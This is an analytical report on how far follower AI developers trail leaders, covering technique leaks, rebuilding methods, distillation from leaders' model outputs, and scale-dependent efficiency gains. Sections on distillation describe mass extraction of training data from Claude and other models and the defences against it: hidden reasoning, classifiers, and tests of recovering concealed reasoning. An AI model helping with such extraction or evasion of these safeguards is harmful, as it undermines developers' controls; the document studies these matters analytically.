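If a follower gets new techniques six months late, it falls further behind when progress is faster. On Amodei's scale, that delay widens the gap from 20 points to about 25 if efficiency improves 3x a year, and to 30 if it improves 10x a year.

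The time lag behaves differently. If both budgets are constant, it is the earlier lag plus the delay:

ln ρ / ln g + τ

With a half-year delay, the follower is 31 months behind if efficiency improves 3x a year and 18 months behind if it improves 10x. Faster progress widens the ratio between the two developers' effective compute but shortens the lag, which never falls below the delay τ. If both developers also expand their compute 4x a year, a half-year delay adds less than three months to the lag at 3x efficiency growth, because the follower's new chips make up for some of the missing techniques.

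One can also express a known efficiency shortfall as a delay. Liang Wenfeng estimated that DeepSeek needed four times the computing power for the same results, which corresponds to a lag of 15 months if efficiency improves 3x a year, or seven months if it improves 10x a year.

The formula keeps the delay fixed as progress speeds up, which may be wrong. If better AI models help researchers invent techniques, they may also help others copy those techniques. If progress sped up from 3x to 9x a year and the delay halved, the ratio would stay the same.

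### Papers and published models

Followers can read the code of any open-weight model. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) traced where three core blocks of each model's code came from, using the language models in a public code library run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Of the 48 designs added in 2025, 39 took at least two blocks from another model, compared with 1 of 12 in 2022. Meta's Llama supplied 80 of the 288 borrowed blocks, and DeepSeek-V3 was second with 13. In the part he compared line by line, Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama by two added lines, two changed lines and an optional setting that is off by default.

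These counts exaggerate the trend. Around 2024 the library's maintainers began writing new models as edits of older ones, and Türkoğlu can't separate the effect of this practice from real changes in design. Shared code also doesn't prove that one developer learned the design from another.

To train a model, a follower also needs to know more than its design. Of 40 technical reports that Türkoğlu sampled, only one gave the mixture of training data, the number of tokens and the compute together. The reports contained 73 claims of something new in design or training. Only 19 had a comparison that changed that one thing and held model size, data and tokens fixed, and 34 had no comparison. Two language models read the reports and a third settled their disagreements, so individual counts may be off. Still, a follower who reads such a report usually learns what the developer did but not which parts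 helped. Earlier research that Türkoğlu cites found that most proposed changes to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, brought no improvement when tested in one shared implementation. Followers therefore have to spend compute on experiments to learn which published ideas work.

### Conversations and job moves

Many techniques are simple enough to pass on in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), drew on 20 experts in AI and security. Participants said that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company can keep a model's parameters on a few guarded servers, but its techniques are in code, documents, messages and employees' heads.

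Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a rough estimate of the resulting delay in *How useful is the information you get* (2026). He guessed that working inside a leading AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He often hears about one company from friends at another, and reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the result behind Chinchilla before DeepMind published it. His guess concerns information useful for safety research, to someone with unusually good contacts, and he thinks techniques are the least important part of that information. A Chinese developer with fewer such contacts may wait longer to learn about new techniques.

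Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) reviews a large economic literature that treats such moves as a main way technical know-how spreads, though it concerns companies that use AI in general, not the few that build leading models. Companies try to stop this, and Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, describe several lawsuits in which AI companies accused departing employees of taking secrets to a competitor.

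Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that using a stolen training recipe requires enough compute, data and skilled engineers, so a rival with a large cluster gains more from a leak than a small company does.

### Rebuilding a method that is known to work

A follower can also work out a technique for itself, which is easier once someone has shown that it is possible. The best-documented case comes from biology. At the end of 2020, Google's DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which was far more accurate than any rival, but described the method only in outline. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, tried to match its accuracy. They knew five features of the method from DeepMind's outline, such as training the whole system together, and tried many ways of combining them.

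Their first successful network passed information back and forth between a protein's sequence and a map of distances within it. They then added a third track for the three-dimensional shape, which went beyond DeepMind's outline and worked better. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 out of 100 on the contest's proteins and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90, according to figures that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) took from a chart. Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

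The rebuilding took seven months. DeepMind published its full method on the same day, so a group that had waited would have had the better program just as soon. The academics were also unusually strong followers, having come second to AlphaFold 2 in the contest. They suspected that part of the remaining gap was due to hardware, because their graphics cards lacked the memory to train on large proteins whole.

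Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish the method. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, and Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 just over an hour later. Yicai's *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1* reports that both companies claimed to have matched o1 in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute, but calls its figure for o1 speculative. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

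Counting from o1's release understates the delay. According to Shlegeris, an early form of o1 existed by November 2023, ten months before the release. Measured from then, DeepSeek and Moonshot were 14 months behind. Before the release, OpenAI could use the technique in its own work, while other companies had at most rumours to go on.

Others then copied DeepSeek, which had published more about R1's training than developers usually do, though not everything. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys many groups that used similar training methods and openly available data to reach comparable performance.

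Reasoning was easy to notice because o1's users could see that it took longer and gave better answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast such techniques with subtle training tricks that leave no visible sign in the finished model. They estimate that some techniques give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, so the τ in the formula is an average. The two rebuilt methods probably spread faster than the many small improvements unknown outside the company, because both are famous breakthroughs, which attract the most effort from rivals.

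### How far developers' methods differ

If techniques spread quickly, developers should get similar results from similar compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tests this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The study uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and leaves out reasoning models because the data don't show how much compute they use to answer. Mertens and his colleagues fitted the equation

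ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(c) + period + developer + residual

where y is a model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses, and c is its training compute. The period term is the same for every model released in one of three periods, so it captures shared progress. The developer term captures what one company does better than others in every period, and the residual covers whatever is peculiar to a single model. They found β = 0.79, which means that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

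Any of the other terms can be converted into the multiple of compute that would have the same effect, which is 10^(term/β). The shared gain between the first and last periods was 0.69, which gives the 7.5x mentioned earlier. But the whole gain came between the first and second periods, so it would be unwise to derive a yearly rate from it. Developers differed by much more. Nvidia and Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

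If efficiency improves 3x a year, a 61x advantage would mean a delay of 3.7 years, which is longer than the period the data cover. Most of the advantage must therefore come from something other than techniques arriving late. The developer term also includes better training data and training on a stronger model's outputs, which both help small models a lot. Nvidia and Microsoft didn't make the best models of the time, either. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about 10x, but the margin of error is so wide that it may have had none. We can't tell from the study how far the leaders' secrets put them ahead.

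The results are clearer on why models improved at the top and the bottom. The table splits the improvement into the equation's terms for two cases. The first runs from the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second runs from the first model to score at least 15% to the smallest model that later did.

| Source of the change | Best model (score rose from 30% to 85%) | Smallest model scoring 15% |
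|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

At the frontier, the almost 5,000-fold growth in compute accounts for more than all of the improvement. At the low end, the compute major developers used to reach the same score fell 50-fold, with shared and private methods contributing about equally. Including small developers makes the fall close to 8,000-fold, though Mertens and colleagues give that figure without showing the calculation. The compute figures for large closed models, including GPT-4.5, are a third party's estimates. When the researchers excluded those models, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

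Mertens and colleagues conclude that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume. Their data support this for small, efficient models. At the frontier, differences in method were small compared with the growth in compute, so even if techniques spread slowly, this would have held followers back less than their shortage of chips did.

### Whom does copying help more?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho asked whether developers in the Chinese companies' position can make up for such a gap. They might invent techniques faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' techniques, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Ho judges a method by whether it helps the follower much more than the leader.

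He doubts that followers invent faster. A shortage of compute does push them to try risky, unusual ideas, which a leader may avoid because it loses more when a run fails. DeepSeek's inventions show that followers can be very good at this. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and the leaders can pay for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of compute, developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

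Copying helps followers, but Ho thinks it falls well short of closing a tenfold gap. Even a follower that understood a new technique on the day of its release would need about three months to train a model with it. By the formula above, that delay alone raises a tenfold ratio to 13 if efficiency improves 3x a year, and to 18 if it improves 10x. MiniMax and Z.ai have still spent heavily on experiments despite copying. As a rough guide to how much followers benefit from others' research, Ho cites an economic study, which he admits isn't directly comparable, in which a company's market value rose by 2–3% when others working on similar technology spent 10% more on research.

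Training on a leader's outputs is the only approach that clearly favours followers, and Ho guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. He concludes, from what he calls limited evidence, that followers with a tenth of the leader's compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He also wrote that AI companies were leaking these breakthroughs to anyone who went to the right parties. By the formula, getting every technique late puts a follower at the same disadvantage as having a tenth of the compute if the delay is 2.1 years and algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year,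 or if the delay is one year and it improves 10x a year. Known delays have mostly been shorter, partly because of the leaks that worried him. His prediction would become plausible if progress sped up well beyond 10x a year, or if the leaks stopped.

### Secrecy and copying in return

AI companies are disclosing less than they used to. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (Albergotti, 2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warned that a "really narrow set of actors" could end up with insights that are hard to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on disclosure, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the least disclosed subjects. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over what outside evaluators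 publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets.

Leaders may also release fewer models. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in November that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release. Rivals learned from o1 that a new method worked, but they might not learn this from models that the companies keep to themselves. Shlegeris expects more secrecy if one company pulls clearly ahead, because competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training them.

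Followers, by contrast, have published a great deal, and the leaders are free to use it. The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models* reports that Meta formed special teams to study and mimic R1. OpenAI, which has some of the most compute, may also have improved its efficiency with a published academic idea. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, saves compute by a method called recurrent depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post, relays a press report that the method resembles one that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025.

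The delay formula can include this return flow. Suppose the follower contributes a share s of all progress and publishes it, so that the leader gets it at once, while the follower gets the leader's techniques τ years late. The follower then lags only on the leader's share, and the ratio is

ρ·g^((1−s)τ)

If the follower contributes a quarter of all progress and waits half a year for the rest, a tenfold advantage in compute becomes an effective advantage of 15x when efficiency improves 3x a year, and 24x when it improves 10x a year. If growing secrecy stretches the delay to a year, these become 23x and 56x. The follower could respond by keeping its own techniques secret. With a half-year delay in both directions, the leader's advantage would be 13x or 18x, a modest gain for the follower, which would give up the users and outside help that open models attract. Some followers are already moving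 that way. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed.

If the follower publishes everything, the ratio in this formula can't fall below ρ, no matter how fast techniques spread or how inventive the follower is. To get below ρ, the follower needs a source of efficiency that the leader can't use equally well.

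## How much does a follower gain by training on the leader's outputs?

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs, helps followers but can't take the leader further ahead, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Estimates based on a few experiments and rough calculations suggest that distillation helps a follower as much as tripling or quadrupling its compute. That would roughly halve the time lag of a follower with a tenth or a sixteenth of the leader's compute. The gain lasts only as long as the leader lets others use its best models.

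### How distillation saves compute

In its original, stricter sense, distillation means training a smaller model to match the probabilities a larger one gives to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the larger model's text, so Anson Ho calls the current use of the word inaccurate in his essay for Epoch AI.

A follower saves compute mainly on reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American developers have nearly run out of internet text and now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. If a model in such training solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, its developer needs about a hundred attempts to get one good solution. A follower can usually get one from a stronger model in one or two attempts, then train its own model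 to imitate that solution.

Distillation takes little text. Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, at six FLOP per parameter per token. That is roughly a five-thousandth of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1. But the follower still has to pretrain its model on ordinary text first, which takes far more compute than distillation.

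Leaders also distil their own models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions. This kind of distillation only makes existing capabilities cheaper to run.

### Evidence from distilled models

The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the outputs of its R1 model. Ho compares their scores with R1's on AIME (a mathematics competition for school students), MATH (a set of competition-style problems) and GPQA (a set of science questions). Active parameters are the parameters a model uses for each token.

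| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Skill at mathematics passes to a small model much more easily than scientific knowledge does. A model trained on R1's outputs, with a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, scores 84% on MATH. On GPQA it scores 34%, not far above the 25% that random guessing would get on questions with four options.

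Ho also estimates the pretraining compute that distillation saves by comparing the distilled models with others that reach the same scores. The saving is several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. He distrusts both numbers because they are so far apart. R1 has also nearly reached the ceiling on MATH, so a score in the nineties there is weak evidence of general ability.

He therefore looks for cases where a distilled model does well on many tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on six times fewer tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats 6x as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. He also thinks OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, judging by how quickly they run.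 People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

Olmo 3 needed less training text and the mini models needed fewer parameters, but neither saving converts easily into compute. Ho's guess of a several-fold compute saving therefore rests on weak evidence. He expects a larger saving for a narrow skill.

### Where the gain runs out

A small model can't hold everything a large one knows. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, therefore concludes that export controls also reduce what a developer can gain from distillation, because a developer with few chips can only train and run a small model.

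Benchmark scores may also overstate how capable distilled models are. Their developers can choose training questions that resemble well-known benchmarks, and Ho notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models built by unauthorised distillation only appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this no longer consistently held, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. But one model's good result can't settle whether benchmarks overstate the gains from distillation, since Z.ai may have developed those skills through its own training.

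Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, argues that reinforcement learning is also necessary, because reasoning well in many settings typically takes large-scale training by trial and error, which imitation can't fully replace. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he adds that most distillation is fairly benign and consists of using a strong model to clean up and refine existing data. He expects targeted data to bring large gains in a particular skill.

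Finally, a follower can't train on a model's outputs until it has access to the model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. However well distillation works, the follower's lag can't fall below that delay plus the time it needs to collect data and train. If American developers held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, but the American developers would lose sales.

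### From a compute ratio to months

ChinaTalk also reports an IFP estimate that distillation cuts the top American developers' lead over Chinese ones by about 6.5 months. The American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute, counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should otherwise produce a lead of about 13 months.

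The earlier formula for the time lag can show what these numbers imply. If distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute by d, the lag becomes

τ = ln(ρ/d) / ln g

Without distillation, d is 1. A ratio of 16 and a lag of 13 months then imply that effective compute grows by a factor of

g = 16^(12/13) ≈ 13

each year. That is close to the 12x in the earlier example. Halving the lag to 6.5 months requires d = 4, because 4 is the square root of 16. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes the same estimate in this way, as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

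The lag in months depends on the assumed growth rate of effective compute. At 3x a year, a fourfold gain would cut the lag from 30 months to 15. At 60x a year, it would cut the lag from 8 months to 4. The formula also treats d as a constant, although d probably shrinks as the follower's compute falls further behind and its models become smaller.

IFP's 2026 report on automated AI research puts the American compute advantage at about 10x and the lead at about eight months, and says that countering distillation could add about seven more. A 15-month lead without distillation implies that effective compute grows 6.3x a year and that distillation is worth about 3x in effective compute. But the report also says that training efficiency alone may be improving at least 10x a year, which is inconsistent with 6.3x because growth in physical compute should add to that. The seven-month estimate comes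 from the American AI industry, which wants the government to act against distillation.

All of these estimates put the effect at about half the lead, and so does Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because IFP calibrated its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, which are also Ho's main evidence, and nobody can observe how far behind Chinese developers would be without American models. Epoch AI has measured an average gap of seven months, which is close to IFP's prediction with distillation. But the formula would give the same gap without distillation if the compute ratio were about 4.5 instead of 16.

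ChinaTalk suspects that following the leader is worth more than 6.5 months in total, because followers benefit from more than distillation. Leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply some months later. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and China's access to restricted chips. This claim gives no separate value for distillation, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures.

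### Accusations and denials

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting training data from its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and focused on programming. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times what it took to distil R1. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all regarded this as a breach of contract under their terms of service. Anthropic has since asked Congress to clarify that such distillation is illegal.

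In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and that Alibaba alone accounted for 151 million exchanges. The report undercuts an earlier inference in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that large technology groups relied on distillation less, because they had not been accused of it. According to the article, developers inside these groups can draw on data from the group's other businesses, while independent developers such as Moonshot have few other sources.

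Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, and valued the extracted capabilities in the billions of dollars. They also claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million.

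China's foreign ministry called these accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to its own scientific work. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese developers also reject the claim that distillation explains their advances. In July, Beijing accused American companies of copying Chinese models, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a press report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help generate early training data for its Inkling model.

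Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because the accusing companies hold the usage records. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones, and some have identified themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. That is consistent with distillation, but a model could also pick up such phrases from chatbot conversations on the internet. Even if every accusation is true, the number of messages doesn't show how much training on them improved the models. Lambert judged that the campaigns Anthropic reported in February probably had very mixed effects.

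Some analysts give more credit to Chinese engineering. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had cut the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, about tenfold. This can explain why their models are cheap, but it explains less of why they stay close to the frontier, since American developers can adopt any method a Chinese company publishes.

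### What the leading developers are doing about it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation attempts in early 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. The Forum objects only to what it calls adversarial distillation, and warns that a copy may have the original's capabilities without its safety measures. Kratsios has made a similar distinction, and LawAI quotes him calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

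Anthropic and OpenAI also hide their models' full reasoning and use automated classifiers to flag suspicious requests. Hiding the reasoning protects most when the answer alone reveals little, as when a mathematics problem's answer is a single number. OpenAI says testers' success rate in recovering the hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but warns that the measures may not work for long. It now also charges for requests its models refuse, and its defences might reduce its revenue by 5–7%.

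If Anthropic's figure is right, a company that had collected 100 billion tokens would now get 1 to 10 billion. That range includes the 4 billion that were enough to distil R1, so a determined follower might still learn a narrow skill. But those 4 billion tokens included R1's complete reasoning, and a model learns less from answers without the reasoning.

Tom's Hardware estimated late in 2026 that the lag of Chinese models could grow from three to six months to about nine if distillation became harder. With IFP's compute ratio of 16 and growth of 13x a year, a nine-month lag would mean that distillation was still worth about 2.3x as much compute. The United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so a longer lag could come from those rules or from harder distillation.

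## Do efficiency techniques pay off more for those with more compute?

The calculations so far assume that a technique multiplies every developer's compute by the same factor once they adopt it, which is wrong for some of the most important techniques. The transformer, for example, saves more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so developers with large runs gained the most from it. Such a technique widens the leader's advantage even if every follower adopts it on the same day. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the extra disadvantage today is probably modest, but researchers have measured the effect only on very small models.

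Inventing a technique has often taken little compute, but developers still spend most of their research compute on experiments, partly because small tests don't reliably predict how a technique will perform at full size.

### When the gain grows with compute

Suppose a technique multiplies a developer's compute C by m·C^δ, where m is a constant and δ measures how strongly the gain depends on scale. Effective compute is then m·C^(1+δ), and the ratio between leader and follower becomes

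E_L / E_F = (m·C_L^(1+δ)) / (m·C_F^(1+δ)) = ρ^(1+δ)

If δ is zero, the ratio is ρ, as before. A positive δ favours the leader and a negative δ favours the follower.

| δ | Ratio if the follower has a tenth of the compute | Ratio if it has a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7.9 | 63 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 12.6 | 158 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 631 |

On Amodei's scale, a tenfold compute ratio is worth 20 points when δ is zero, 22 points at 0.1 and 28 points at 0.4.

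The ratio widens once, when both developers adopt the technique, and widens again only if another technique makes gains depend more on scale. The time lag grows only slightly if the follower is also buying chips, because its multiplier rises as its compute grows. With δ = 0.1, efficiency improving 3x a year and constant compute budgets, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 28 months behind instead of 25. If both developers also expand their compute 4x a year, the lag is just under 12 months instead of 11.

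*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme hypothetical case in which better algorithms can raise capability only up to the square of the developer's training compute. Once both developers reach their limits, a leader with ten times the follower's compute would have 100 times its capability, which corresponds to δ = 1. The follower could know every technique and still be unable to benefit from most of them.

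### Sorting techniques by scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided techniques into two kinds. Compute-independent techniques bring similar gains at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help a lot in large runs but do little, or even harm performance, in small ones. The team estimated gains from published results, then trained small models to check the classification.

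The transformer had the largest estimated gain, 20x to 50x. In the 2017 paper that introduced it, a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP translated English to French at least as well as an older system trained with 7.7 × 10^19. A larger transformer matched a combination of older systems while using about a fiftieth of their compute. Techniques in the compute-independent group had much smaller gains. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range, and rotary position embeddings, which record the order of words, were each worth about 1.7x.

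Multi-query attention saves memory by letting parts of a model share stored information. In the original 2019 tests, it saved almost no training compute but made generating text about 12 times faster. Sanderson and colleagues class it as compute-dependent because memory becomes a bigger problem as models grow. But saving memory makes a model cheaper to run and doesn't help a leader train a better one with the same compute.

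For their own tests, they trained reduced versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding techniques to a baseline model and comparing how many training steps each version needed to reach the same loss. A multiplier below 1 means that the technique increased the compute needed.

| Technique | Class | Multiplier, 50 million parameters | Multiplier, 110 million parameters |
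|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token relates to only some of the others) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to do the same calculation) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent techniques together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

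The compute-dependent techniques improved with size, as predicted, but neither produced a gain. The three compute-independent techniques lost about half of their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. Taken literally, these results mean that the compute-independent techniques help small developers more than large ones. But if that trend continued, they would be useless in a model only a few times larger, and developers of far larger models use them or similar techniques. The tests covered only two model sizes, which is too few to fit a trend. The measurements are also noisy. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline on the larger model, which is hard to reconcile with its multiplier of 0.96.

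Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, guessed in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent techniques account for perhaps 99% of the total gain from algorithms so far. The guess comes mainly from published estimates for the transformer and its variants, since the experiments found no gain from compute-dependent techniques.

### Changing the slope of the scaling law

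A stronger test is to train old and new designs at many sizes and compare how quickly their losses fall as compute increases. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, does this for the transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which the transformer replaced. For each design, it estimates the scaling law's exponent α, which is larger when loss falls faster.

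The LSTM had α = 0.067, an early form of the transformer had 0.089, and a modern transformer had 0.093. To find δ, one can ask how much compute the old design would need to match the new one. If the new design has exponent α₁ and the old one α₀, the answer grows as C^(α₁/α₀), so

δ = α₁/α₀ − 1

Going from the LSTM to the modern transformer, δ is about 0.39, which turns a tenfold compute advantage into an effective advantage of 24x. From the early to the modern transformer, δ is only about 0.04, and the effective advantage is 11x. The smaller improvements the researchers tested therefore helped large and small developers almost equally.

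The 24x figure is measured in LSTM-equivalent compute, so it doesn't mean that today's leaders are 24x ahead. A leader with ten times the follower's chips still has ten times as much compute for training transformers. That extra compute removes 19% of the avoidable loss with transformers, compared with 14% with LSTMs. But both developers also have less avoidable loss left with transformers. If we extend the fitted curves to a follower with 10^22 FLOP and a leader with 10^23, the gap in loss is 0.19 with LSTMs and 0.15 with transformers. So the leader's relative advantage grew, but its absolute advantage in loss shrank.

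Switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text also helped large runs most, because Kaplan's rule gets worse as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives compute savings of about 7x at 10^23 FLOP and 18x at 10^24. This assumes that developers would have followed Kaplan's rule at those scales, and it is unclear how many did.

The researchers then extrapolated to typical large training runs of 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They estimated a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM, combining 352x from the transformer, 3.7x from Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and training data, and 2.6x from techniques that work equally well at all scales. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. At about 10^15 FLOP, all the techniques they tested together gave only a 7.9x gain.

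The measured yearly rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. If nobody invents anything but developers keep training the same kind of transformer with more compute each year, their measured efficiency still rises by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, though it doesn't rise relative to an ordinary transformer.

A follower whose budget doesn't grow improves only at the rate of efficiency gains at constant compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calculates this rate from an earlier version of the MIT estimates. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 13 months instead of every seven. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a constant budget would be 43 months behind, compared with 25 months at 3x a year. A legal limit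 on the size of training runs would also delay a given capability for longer than a 3x rate implies.

### From small experiments to current models

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics cards, and their largest models had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI objects that they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the slope greatly change the result. If the difference between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be about 485x or 36,000x instead of 3,360x, even with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. The LSTM might also have scaled better if the researchers had tuned it more at each size.

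In earlier work, Ho and colleagues tested for a change in slope in the data behind their 3x estimate, judged it negligible, and assumed that gains are the same at every scale. Their data came from published models, where compute grew as methods improved, so a change in slope is hard to detect. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption in the Rosetta Stone paper and left the question to future research.

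Later evidence points in both directions. Mixture-of-experts models use only a few of their many specialised parts on each token. The MIT researchers assumed this design gives a 2x gain at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies that put the gain at 7x and 20x for particular runs and found that it grows with compute. Forethought also expects reinforcement learning to work better at scale, because small models rarely solve hard problems and so have few successes to learn from, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

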